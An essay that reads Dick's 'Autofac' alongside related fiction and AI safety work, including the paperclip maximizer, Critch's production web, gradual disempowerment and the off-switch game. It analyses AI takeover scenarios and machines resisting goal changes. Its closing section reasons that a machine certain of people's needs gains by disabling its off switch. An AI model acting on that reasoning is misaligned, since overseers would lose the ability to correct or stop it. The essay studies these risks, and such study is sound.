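The penalty increases the shortfall that triggers it, unlike a thermostat, which warms a room that is too cold. Suppose a family has to use up 100 units of goods a month but can manage only 95, and the Board adds any shortfall to the next month's quota. The family falls 5 units short in the first month, so the second month's quota is 105 and it falls 10 short. After a year it is 60 units behind, although it has consumed as much as it could every month.

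Morey solves the problem by having robots use up the goods, and this makes him a hero. In the example, a robot that wore out 10 units a month would clear the family's arrears in a year. *Frederik Pohl*, Ansible's review of the later collection *Midas World*, notes that the Board requires the robots to have "satisfaction circuits". Presumably a robot has to get some satisfaction from the goods, not just wear them out, to count as a consumer. Autofac in the 2018 episode seems to make a similar distinction when it builds its customers.

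Making less would be simpler than Morey's solution, which frees people from the goods but leaves the factories running. It also removes the last thing that could have slowed production, the limit on how much people can eat. M. J. Ryder, quoted in Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016), argues that Pohl's people become increasingly like machines. By the end of the story, machines have also taken over consumption, the task that had been left to people.

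When Pohl collected the stories in 1983, he added an opening story that explains where the surplus comes from. An inventor discovers a source of cheap energy and wants it to benefit humanity. Corporations take control of it and encourage wasteful consumption, so people cause the overproduction, at least at first.

In "The Man Who Ate the World" (1956), the failure is in the consumer. According to Jung in *GMRC Review*, robots bring up a boy in place of his parents, and he learns only to consume. As an adult he can't stop consuming, and he builds robots that make robots that destroy robots, which eventually threatens everyone else. A psychologist cures him by giving him back his teddy bear. Jung calls the ending a cop-out, which is fair, but it is one of the few in this group in which somebody deals with the cause.

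### A factory that needs no buyers

Pohl came much closer to "Autofac" in "The Waging of the Peace" (*Galaxy*, August 1959, according to Telltale Books' *The Waging of the Peace*). After a nuclear war, Jack Tighe, the mayor of a small town, has become president and banned advertising and every other sales technique. But automatic factories, buried underground and nearly impossible to damage, keep sending out consumer goods. One floods a small-town Buick dealer, Bill Cossett, with new cars. Cossett asks Tighe to relax the ban so that he can sell them, and is conscripted into the force besieging the factory.

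Tighe's ban makes sense against ordinary companies, which eventually have to cut production if they cannot persuade people to buy. These factories don't depend on sales, so the cars keep coming under the ban, and the dealer loses the means of getting rid of them.

The siege does no better. Defended trucks bring the goods out, and the army uses up scarce ammunition destroying them, while the factories adapt to each kind of attack. Then Tighe's secretary suggests getting inside disguised as raw materials. Cossett and his colleagues get in this way and cut off the factory's supply. The bomb gets into the Kansas City autofac in much the same way, because even an armoured factory has to take in the materials it processes.

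At the picnic to celebrate, another truck drives out. The soldiers destroy it, and shiny objects float from the broken crates. The factory can now make its products out of force fields instead of materials, and people will have no way to get rid of the old models.

Pohl's factory needs no ore. The idea is a joke, but it removes the one limit that Dick's settlers could count on. O'Neill's plan depended on a shortage of minerals, and nobody could bait Pohl's factory with anything. However, such a factory would also have no reason to strip the Earth, so Cossett's country would end up with far too many Buicks while its mines stayed untouched.

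No source documents Pohl borrowing from "Autofac", though the stories are similar enough to make a reader suspect it, especially since Pohl was by then doing some of Gold's work on the magazine that had printed Dick's story. Pohl had also been writing about unwanted abundance since "The Midas Plague", so he could have reached the idea on his own.

### Weapons that redesign themselves

Dick wrote about factories running without people two years before "Autofac". In *Second Variety* (Dick, 1953), the Soviet Union has almost won a war when factories deep underground behind its lines, which once made atomic projectiles, begin to make "claws", small robots with spinning blades. Technicians on the Moon, where the American bloc's governments have taken refuge, improve the designs, and the claws become so dangerous that people stay well away from the machinery that makes them.

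United Nations soldiers protect themselves with a metal wrist tab that gives off radiation, disabling nearby claws until the wearer leaves. The tab has no effect on the factories. The claws sense the warmth of living things and attack them regardless of side, so they will also attack a United Nations soldier who loses his tab.

The designers had therefore relied on the tabs to protect their own side, without making that protection part of the claws' goal. The tabs work only while the claws are vulnerable to the radiation. The factories begin designing new types of their own, and these have lead linings. Dick doesn't say whether the linings are meant to defeat the tabs. They may be meant to shield the machines from the radiation that lies in pools all over the battlefield, but either way the tabs no longer protect the soldiers.

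The new types also look human. One is a wounded soldier on a crutch, and another is a thin boy called David who clutches a teddy bear and asks to come along. Soldiers take them into their bunkers, and once one is inside, it lets in the others.

Major Hendricks, an American officer, discovers this on his way to talk to the Russians. Back at his own bunker, he radios his men and orders them to come up. Each time, a flat voice that gives their names answers, "Come down." The scene reverses O'Neill's interview with the factory representative, in which he can't get an order through to a machine. Here a machine has taken over the channel that carried orders between people, and Hendricks works out what has happened only because it will not obey him.

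Klaus and Tasso have come with Hendricks from the Russian side. Tasso drags him away from the bunker while Klaus is still fighting. When Klaus catches up, she shoots him, and he turns out to be a machine, although he had told Hendricks that the claws were inflexible, "machines with one purpose". Tasso then takes the only seat in a hidden rocket by force and persuades the injured Hendricks to tell her the signal for finding the Moon Base. After she leaves, he sees a line of identical Tassos walking toward him.

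At the end of "Second Variety", Hendricks realises that Tasso's variety of machine designed the bomb she used to clear the bunker, and that it was meant to destroy the other varieties. He feels a little better, because the machines are already making weapons to use against each other. In "Autofac", O'Neill deliberately sets the machines against each other, and the settlers lose their food supply as a result.

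The copying in "Second Variety" is more limited than in "Autofac". A claw can't make another claw, and nobody sees a factory build another factory. The underground lines alter the design from one model to the next and keep what works, which is close to the evolution that Edward Moore warned against in his 1956 proposal for artificial plants. The threat to the Moon is also less certain than Hendricks thinks. A bunker falls when one machine lets in hundreds waiting outside, but Tasso is travelling alone. She would have to do the damage herself or get the Moon's industry to make more of her kind.

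SF Encyclopedia traces the idea that machinery might become a self-sustaining, evolving form of life to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), and places John Sladek's novel *The Reproductive System* (1968, published in the United States as *Mechasm*) among the satires on this theme. In the novel, a failing toy company gets government money to build machines that reproduce themselves, and the machines escape and start eating metal. Sladek's machines are built because people need a grant, whereas Dick's are built because of war.

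### A salesman that accepts one answer

In Dick's "Sales Pitch" (1954), the unwanted product is a single robot that sells itself. Advertisements and robot salesmen constantly harass Ed Morris and his wife, and Ed dreams of emigrating to Proxima, where only a few thousand people live. A robot comes to their door to sell them a "fasrad". According to the plot summary in The World Dick Made's *Sales Pitch*, it smashes their furniture and appliances before they learn that the robot is the fasrad, a Fully Automatic Self-Regulating Android (Domestic). It repairs the damage to show what it can do, demands that they buy it and won't accept a refusal. Ed flees in his small commuter ship. By the end, according to Inventaire's *Sales Pitch*, the robot has driven him mad.

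(The World Dick Made gives the date as January 1954. June is more likely, because Philip K. Dick Fans records that the manuscript reached Dick's agent only on November 19, 1953.)

The fasrad stops once someone pays for it, which anyone could do in a minute. In that respect Ed is much better off than Perine, who couldn't produce milk for the autofacs to detect. But the fasrad's rule doesn't allow for a customer who says no. A human salesman gives up out of shame or because the next house may be more promising, and the fasrad apparently has neither reason.

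It also creates some of the need it offers to meet, since the Morrises would have had no broken furniture to repair without it. The autofacs unintentionally do something similar on a larger scale by keeping all the equipment.

Readers hated *Sales Pitch*. In his note on it for the 1980 collection *The Golden Man*, Dick agreed that it was a "superdowner" and wrote that he would now have the man and the robot become partners and friends. That would give Ed company, but it is an odd fix, because a robot that befriends its customers would probably sell better than one that wrecks their houses.

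### The player as the optimizer

All these stories put the reader on the side of the people, but in *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the American designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player acts as the machine. The game is a playable version of the paperclip maximizer, Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into facilities for making paperclips.

At first the player clicks a button to make each clip and sells the clips to the public. If the price is too high, stock piles up and there is no money for wire, so the market limits production much as Interweave Consulting says it should. The player buys machines that make clips automatically and earns the trust of the AI's human operators, which brings more processors and memory. Eventually the AI takes control of humanity and no longer needs to sell anything. The customers disappear from the game, which removes the only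 reason to make fewer clips. Self-copying probes then spread through space and turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

No number of clips counts as enough, so production ends only when no other matter remains. In the final stage, the player can take apart the AI's own equipment, including its processors and memory, to make the last few clips.

Players keep going through the end of the world, with little thought for the customers, because they want to see the number go up or find out what comes next, not because they want paperclips. This is the only work in the group in which production can always be stopped, since players can close the browser at any time, but nothing in the game gives them a reason to do so.

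### What "Autofac" combines

| Work | What is produced | What should stop it | Why that fails | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" | Bathwater | A spoken word | The apprentice has forgotten it | The master stops the brooms |
| *Blame!* | Buildings | An order from a person with the right gene | People have lost the gene | Nobody regains control |
| "The Midas Plague" | Consumer goods | Lack of demand | The law makes people consume | Robots use up the goods |
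| "The Waging of the Peace" | Consumer goods | A ban on selling, then a siege | The factories need no buyers and adapt to attack | The factory stops needing materials |
| "Second Variety" | Killing machines | A radiation tab | New models have lead linings | One machine leaves for the Moon |
| "Sales Pitch" | One robot | The customer's refusal | Only a sale counts | The robot drives Ed mad |
| *Universal Paperclips* | Paperclips | Lack of buyers | The AI no longer has to sell | No other matter remains |
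| "Autofac" | Supplies for survivors | Production by other people | The network holds the machines | The factory blows up but leaves seeds |

"Autofac" contains most of the failures in the table. The people who knew the commands are dead, so the survivors cannot control the machines, as in *Blame!*. Refusing the factory representative has as little effect as refusing the fasrad. The factories adapt to attack, fight one another and finally copy themselves. All of this happens within a single system and follows from its orders.

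Other stories also combine several of these elements. "Second Variety" has unattended factories, a protection that stops working, a war between machines and a possible escape into space. "The Waging of the Peace" has factories that survive everything people do to them. Neither story has a stopping rule as reasonable as the Institute's in "Autofac".

The other difference is that people need what the autofacs make. The apprentice wanted water for only one bath, Cossett's customers have more cars than they can use, and nobody benefits from having a claw nearby. People in those stories would lose little or nothing if production stopped, so the only difficulty is stopping it. The settlers in "Autofac" also have to find something to live on afterwards.

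## The paperclip maximizer and the "production web" compared with the autofac

The AI that players control in *Universal Paperclips* began as an example in philosophy. Bostrom mentions paperclips only twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper about superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

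Paperclips first come up in a warning against expecting a superintelligence to have human motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no wish for freedom, but it could just as easily want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and then it would resist "with all its might" anyone who tried to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. Its top goal becomes making paperclips, and it turns the whole Earth, then more and more of space, into facilities for making them.

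Bostrom's paperclip maximizer turns the Earth into paperclip factories, which is closer to Dick than the popular retellings in which the Earth turns into paperclips. Building factories first also yields more clips. Suppose a factory can spend a year either making a million clips or building another factory like itself. If it makes clips for ten years, it produces ten million. If it and its copies build factories for nine years and make clips in the tenth, 512 factories produce 512 million clips. A machine whose only goal is the final total should put off making clips for as long as it can. The autofacs work in the opposite order. They deliver goods for years, and O'Neill and Morrison find the seeds only after the Kansas City factory is in ruins.

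Bostrom usually gets the credit for the example. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry, dates the first description to the 2003 paper. It also explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips don't stir up the feelings that curing cancer or winning wars would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's part in the paperclip example is harder to determine. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was writing about the same dangers at the time. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's works, but only on whether an AI confined to a box could persuade its handlers to release it and on what it would mean for an AI to be friendly. Bostrom credits no one for the paperclip example. It could have come up in discussion between the two before either published it, but that can't be determined from the paper.

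Bostrom used the paperclip example again in *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached many more readers, including the novelist Deni Ellis Béchard. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, Béchard describes pausing over the passage while wondering what an AI aligned with our values would do. In the resulting novel, everyone on Earth wakes up alone in a room. The AI has separated them forever to protect them, and gives each of them a private world built from their desires.

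Dick's network is more like Béchard's machine than Bostrom's, because it too has a goal people would endorse. The settlers did want milk, whereas nobody wants a planet of paperclips. Bostrom also allows for this kind of failure in his 2003 paper, where he warns of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something people need to flourish.

### From a harmless goal to a ruined planet

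The 2003 paper states the conclusion but only part of the argument. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017) includes the missing steps. It is the text of a talk Nate Soares gave at Google when he was MIRI's executive director.

The argument starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding actions that serve an objective, so an observer can't infer a machine's objective from its skill. People often object that a clever enough machine would drop a silly goal. Soares answers that engineers could build a machine that gets bored with its task, but they could also build one that never gets bored and keeps searching for higher-scoring actions. The thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones people will build, and it allows for a brilliant machine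 whose only goal is to be helpful.

Soares then argues that a machine, whatever its goal, will usually do better if it has more resources, knows more about its surroundings and keeps running. These are instrumental goals, and nobody has to program them in. Soares borrows an example from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, in which a robot has to fetch milk from the supermarket and one of the two routes is much safer than the other. Even without any fear, the robot takes the safe route because it can't fetch the milk if it's destroyed.

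Russell also explains the damage more mathematically. If an outcome depends on n quantities but the machine's objective includes only k of them, where k is smaller than n, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when that raises its score even slightly. A factory scored on delivered milk but not on ore left in the ground has no reason to leave any, so people who care about the ore need to include it in the objective.

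Machines and people then need the same limited resources for different purposes. Soares expects them to compete by default, with a general-purpose AI having a strong advantage. So a goal as harmless as making paperclips could ruin everyone who needs the metal, land or electricity, even if the machine isn't hostile to them.

The argument is easiest to doubt where it moves from what would help a machine to what the machine will do. More resources might help with almost any goal and still not be worth the effort of getting them. A robot that has to fetch one carton of milk gains a lot from choosing a safe road and almost nothing from owning the dairy. Engineers also don't choose goals at random, so the number of imaginable goals that reward acquiring resources is weak evidence about the machines people actually make. The argument also applies only to machines that plan, which rules out a thermostat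 even though it has a goal of sorts.

A machine can gain power without taking it from people. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, meaning things that are useful for many different ends, such as money or control of a technology. It then asks whether people would lose theirs. In "Autofac" they lose it in two stages. First, for five years, the network owns nearly all industry, and the settlers eat well but control nothing. Then the network's priorities change, and the settlers have nothing to bargain with.

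Bostrom argues that a machine whose top goal is X will generally refuse to turn itself into something that pursues Y, because that would make X less likely. He means this as reassurance, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly. By the same reasoning, the paperclip machine will resist correction, and any goal that is good only for a time becomes dangerous. The Institute wrote the network's orders for a population under bombardment, and during the war everyone would have wanted the network to keep following them.

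### Filling a cauldron

None of this explains why a modest goal should be dangerous, such as filling one bath, which has a natural end, unlike making as many clips as possible. Soares uses the example of Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse plays Goethe's apprentice and enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky had already used the same example. At a 2016 conference at New York University, he called the broom a more likely picture of AI run amok than the Terminator, according to Conn's *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

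Soares imagines the broom running a program that gives a full cauldron one point and an empty one nothing. The program predicts the average score for each action the broom could take and picks one with a high predicted score. Since more water can't earn a second point, it seems that the broom should stop when the cauldron is full.

But the broom can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. If p is the probability that it is, the expected score is

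p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so the broom raises its score by becoming surer. Suppose each trip to the well removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Trips | Chance that the cauldron is full | Gain from the last trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

The gain from each trip shrinks but never reaches zero. If extra trips carry no penalty, raising the probability that the cauldron is full from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth another trip, and so is every increase after that. Soares suggests that more water could help if the cauldron has a leak, or if "full" means slightly above the brim. *Superintelligence* has a similar case, in which an AI ordered to make a million paperclips can always count them again in case it got the number wrong.

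An obvious fix is to subtract points for effort. If the broom loses 0.001 points per trip, the third trip is still worth making and the fourth isn't, so the broom stops at 0.999. This works as long as the penalty covers everything Mickey minds about. A broom that loses points only for trips might score higher by diverting a river through the workshop in one go. Soares makes the same complaint about the score itself, which left out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. People want a machine that fills the cauldron without trying too hard, and Soares says researchers are still looking for a formal way to specify that.

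The autofacs behave much better than the broom in individual deliveries. When the men smash the first load, the truck drops one identical load and starts for home. It doesn't leave extra loads in case the men smash the second, or guard the milk until somebody drinks it. Presumably, either the Institute's tapes limit the effort that goes into a delivery, or the machines follow a routine without calculating the chance of success.

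Their mining has no such limit. Soares notes that a system with a modest overall task can go wrong if one of its parts is maximizing something of its own, such as memory use. "Autofac" is closer to this case than to that of the broom. The network's overall job is to meet the needs of a few settlements, but its search teams hunt for metal as if there could never be enough, and the tungsten war begins when that part of the system overrides the rest.

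### A "spiritual predecessor"

In January 2018, Robertson's Verge article on the television series, *How Electric Dreams updates Philip K. Dick’s Cold War stories*, called "Autofac" a "spiritual predecessor" of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer and of *Universal Paperclips*. The qualifier "spiritual" is appropriate, because there is no sign that Bostrom had "Autofac" in mind. His 2003 paper cites no fiction. The nearest thing to a link is its citation of a book on nanomedicine by Robert Freitas, who discussed "Autofac" in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* in 2004.

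Robertson also says that the factories use up the world's resources to make "useless consumer goods". That describes the sneakers in the episode but not the deliveries in the story, and it makes the two machines look more alike than they are.

| | Autofac | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Supply people until somebody else produces the same goods | Make as many paperclips as possible |
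| Understanding of complaints | Treats them as reports of faulty goods and looks up the answer on tape | Understands them completely and has no reason to act on them |
| Planning | Responds to what has just happened | Looks far ahead and expects people to resist |
| Number of agents | Many factories, each with its own territory | One |
| Growth | Keeps to its borders until the factories fight, then scatters seeds | Expands from the start, across the Earth and into space |
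| Way to stop | A rule that people can't meet without the machines | None, once it is stronger than people |

The plot depends on this difference in planning. A machine that considered people's intentions would have wondered who had left O'Neill's heap of tungsten exactly halfway between two factories that were short of it. The factories learn from past attacks, like the one on the fence in Chicago, but nothing suggests they can anticipate new ones.

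The trap also needs two factories to set against each other, and Bostrom's superintelligence would probably have no rival. It would have little need for fences either, since it could outthink people before they reached them. Bostrom supposes that even an AI on an isolated computer, able only to exchange text, might persuade its handlers to release it. The factory representative repeats its tapes in a flat voice until Morrison hits it with a pipe. A paperclip maximizer's representative would more likely have apologised for the milk and left the settlers feeling that they had won.

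"Autofac" anticipates two features of the paperclip maximizer, a goal that people can't change and a planet used up as a side effect, but not its intelligence. The autofac is powerful and hard to redirect but not very intelligent, and the settlers still lose their food supply. In this respect the story is more worrying than Bostrom's example, because the disaster doesn't require a superintelligence.

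### Are the factories too clever to be so stupid?

Robin Murphy objected on Robotics Through Science Fiction that factories clever enough to withstand attack ought to detect that they are overproducing. Murphy finds mindless automation plausible by itself, but doubts that such a factory could also learn to resist physical and electronic attack.

The independence of goals and intelligence seems to be a complete answer. A factory can defend itself very well and still have a worthless goal, just as the broom can be very good at filling cauldrons.

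But Murphy's complaint is about whether the machines would notice that nobody wants their goods, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover. The thesis allows for a brilliant machine that knows this and carries on regardless, but it doesn't make it likely that such a machine would fail to find out. Skill at reaching a goal normally includes knowing the relevant facts, and for a supplier, how much people need is a very relevant one. If the autofacs were wrong about demand, Murphy would have found a real inconsistency in Dick's story.

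As far as the story shows, the settlers do need the milk. But the network has no instruction that would make their preference for running the dairy themselves a reason to leave. Soares distinguishes between a system's model of the world and its objective. A machine may learn a great deal about human language and wishes, and use that knowledge to do its job, without the knowledge changing what the job is.

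Murphy could fairly reply that this shows only that such a machine is possible, not that anybody would build it. Few engineers would work hard on a system's defences and hardly at all on how it decides when it has finished. However, the Institute was working during a nuclear war, when bombs were a far greater threat to its factories than surplus milk. A narrower kind of intelligence would also be enough. If one part of the network redesigns whatever the enemy has just broken, and another compares h with n each morning, the network can be hard to attack without any part of it checking whether its work still makes sense, as is true of many organisations people have built.

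Soares's talk raises a difficulty about modern AI that neither Dick nor Murphy faces. The Institute wrote its goal on tapes, and O'Neill could have read it if he had got hold of the right ones. Engineers now produce capable systems by training them, which leaves no written goal to read. Soares expects the resulting goals to match the intended ones during training and to diverge in new situations. The precedent is evolution, which selected human beings only for passing on their genes, yet people came to love justice, good food and each other, and they use birth control.

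### Andrew Critch's production web

The paperclip maximizer is a single mind with a single goal, whereas the autofac network is many machines with none in charge. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes ways AI could destroy humanity without any one person or machine being the cause. These scenarios are closer to the autofac network, and Critch mentions Dick's story by name.

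In the main story, researchers publish a new method for combining language and planning, and software firms turn it into a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly their whole job. Companies without it fall behind, so almost all adopt it. The most automated ones strike deals faster and begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, property, construction and utilities. Some can make almost anything with robots, and one writes software that improves the assistant. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Critch calls the result a production web, a group of companies that can run without input from anyone outside it.

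People benefit from this for quite a while. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a case against the companies, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies move to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The companies no longer need to keep people happy, and they gradually use up or ruin resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

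In "Autofac", the factories run out of tungsten and copper, which they need themselves, so the shortage harms them and O'Neill can use it to bait them. A production web that poisons the rivers has no shortage of anything it uses, so there is nothing to bait it with.

Critch refers to Dick in a faster version of the story. There, the companies consist entirely of software, and they win people over with free houses, free food and flattering news. Three of them then cover the Earth with factories that mine materials and build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become

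6^d

factories after d days, which is about 60 million after ten days. After twelve there would be four for every square kilometre of the planet, oceans included. Critch lets the process take months, so materials must hold it back.

To avoid a conflict, the three companies divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors, and each fortifies its own. Critch says that "Autofac" strongly resembles this scenario. Both have factories that build factories, and both have territories, although the Institute drew the autofacs' borders and Critch's companies negotiate theirs. Critch's companies also build defences in case of a later war, whereas the Detroit and Pittsburgh autofacs start arming after their first collision.

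### Who would one switch off?

Critch's stories end in much the same way even when the details change. In one variant, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so the strict countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if someone stops to look in a window or different people lead the way, and it can be easier to persuade everyone to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry out the steps.

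In the production web, competitive pressure to produce corrects any drift back toward human control, because companies that slow down to consult people lose business to those that don't. Switching off one company would achieve little, because another would take its customers.

Unlike the production web, the autofacs don't depend on competition in peacetime. Each factory has a monopoly in its territory and follows the Institute's orders, and it would go on mining if all the others closed. Competition starts only when the tungsten arrives, and from then on the autofacs closely resemble the production web. A factory that kept its trucks running would have less metal for weapons than the neighbour attacking it, so every factory in the war has a reason to abandon its settlers.

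Critch also tells a story about two countries whose automated systems watch each other for signs of attack and are ready to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. Everybody also dies in the version where human officers, under orders to retaliate, make the decision. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories in "Autofac" might not have behaved much better under human managers with the same orders and the same shortage.

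O'Neill understands this more clearly than the other settlers. He stops trying to persuade or break any particular factory and changes the situation they are all in, which is the sort of intervention Critch recommends. But Critch wants less competition and ways for the parties to cooperate, while O'Neill creates as much competition as he can.

The most obvious problem with the production web scenario is that the companies' directors need the same water as everyone else. If each company's software did what its board wanted, it would report that the water was running out and stop when the board told it to. Critch's companies don't do this, partly because their true objectives are large, opaque networks of numbers produced by training. Much of the disaster is then ordinary misalignment, repeated in thousands of companies, and competition explains why the boards let it continue. Critch would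 partly agree. He says that making individual machines care about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure on them are both valuable and arguably both necessary.

It is also unclear how much a company gains by neglecting people. Suppose two companies start out equal and grow at rates proportional to the share of income they reinvest. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 5% on keeping people alive and comfortable. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold (10,000^0.95) and owns 39% of their combined assets. On these numbers, a company that looks after people can survive for a very long time.

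If keeping people happy took half its output, though, it would grow only 100-fold and end up with 1%. The 5% case is probably closer to the truth in a fast-growing economy, since people can eat only so much and supporting them takes a smaller share of output every year. This calculation leaves out speed, which matters more in Critch's account. A company that waits a day for a person to approve a deal may lose it to one that answers in a second, and setting aside output for human welfare won't fix that. The settlers couldn't have relied on this calculation either, since a factory under attack from its neighbours may not be able to spare even 5%.

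### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues generalised this worry in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment", which they contrast with a sudden seizure of control by a machine. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the argument in order to criticise it. In that summary, people lose influence bit by bit as AI becomes better than human experts in one field after another. In the economy, machines take over the work and then the decisions. In culture, material made by AI crowds out what people make and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient state with little room for voters. Institutions gradually stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

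One reason to expect this is that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. An employer needs staff who might strike, a shop needs customers who might go elsewhere, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. By the time "Autofac" begins, the factories need no one's labour or money, so when they suspend their shipments, the settlers have nothing to withhold in return.

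*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is much less pessimistic about scenarios of this sort, guessing that they are ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or one in which a few people gain extreme power. It also argues that handing decisions to machines need not be bad, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might deal with hard problems better and even give people more effective control over their situation. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. The factor of ten depends on one's views about alignment.

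There is a strong objection to treating every handover as a loss, and Dick's story partly supports it. Most of the people waiting by the road would presumably have starved if the Institute hadn't put the factories in charge of supply. The mistake was to make the arrangement last until a condition was met that the machines themselves prevented. A handover to an aligned AI also has to allow for people changing their minds about what they want, unless everyone is sure the AI will notice and go along with the change.

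Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects instead that these accounts leave out society. They treat technology as developing by its own logic while people put up with the results, and the only feedback they include makes things worse. Real societies argue, organise, panic and fight back, and may do so long before the technology arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, where customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and bring it down. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause upheavals, which Jedlička proposes calling a "social singularity". There would then be many more possible futures than a steady slide into irrelevance.

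This is a reasonable criticism of any scenario in which nobody objects. It applies less well to Critch's third variant, in which people appeal to their governments to shut the production web down. The governments find they can't do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, so they leave it running.

The settlers in "Autofac" put up plenty of resistance, and the factories' power over them does end. But the settlers also end the truck deliveries, both to themselves and to everyone else on the network's routes.

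## Research on machines that let themselves be switched off

In Dick's story, people can stop the factories only by wrecking them. Less than five years after its publication, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who made cybernetics famous, warned readers of the journal *Science* about machines that people cannot stop in time.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the common belief that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People could probably work out how such a machine reached its decisions, but perhaps only long after it had finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall. Wiener argues that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt "had better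 be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

In one of the article's examples, which is close to "Autofac", the owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum productivity, and unsalable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The article also discusses Goethe's apprentice, who might have drowned before he found the stopping spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library.

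Once the owner of the bottle factory gets the information he lacks, he can close the plant, as General Motors did at Saginaw. O'Neill has plenty of information and has had five years to act on it, but he has no way to switch the network off. The settlers needed a machine that would accept a correction later. A careful check of the network's purpose by the Institute at the start would not have helped them, because the purpose was right then.

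Wiener saw why a machine that lets itself be switched off might be hard to build. He writes that slave owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help and also completely obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Much of the later research is about how far a designer can combine them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action, and a person can switch the robot off unless it disables the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know exactly what that is. U is the value of the action to the person.

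The robot can act without permission, which gives an average value of E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A person who knows U and chooses sensibly will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never worse than the other two options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than 0 or the average of U.

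Suppose an autofac built this way is about to deliver milk. The delivery has an 80% chance of helping the settlers (worth +10) and a 20% chance of harming them (worth −20), perhaps by discouraging them from starting their own dairy.

| Choice | Delivery would help (80%) | Delivery would harm (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver without asking | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +10 | 0 | 8 |

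Asking is worth 4 points more than delivering because it prevents a 0.2 chance of a 20-point harm. This gives the factory a reason to leave its switch alone, even though it thinks the delivery is probably a good idea.

The calculation assumes that the settlers always answer correctly. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever case they are in, then asking is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

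This is more than 4 only when the error rate e is below one third. At one third, the factory does equally well whether or not it asks, and above that it does better to deliver without asking. If the settlers answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Their own model of human error is gentler than a fixed rate, because in it people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that a person allows the action is

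1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, the settlers would wrongly refuse the helpful milk 27% of the time but wrongly accept the harmful milk only 12% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 5.4, still better than delivering.

### Why the autofac gains nothing by asking

Now suppose the factory is certain that the milk is worth +10. If the settlers never make mistakes, asking and delivering are both worth 10, so asking gains nothing. If they make mistakes at rate e, asking is worth 10 × (1 − e), so delivering without asking is better even when e is small. A machine that is sure what people need, and thinks they sometimes get it wrong, does better by disabling the switch, even if it cares only about their welfare.

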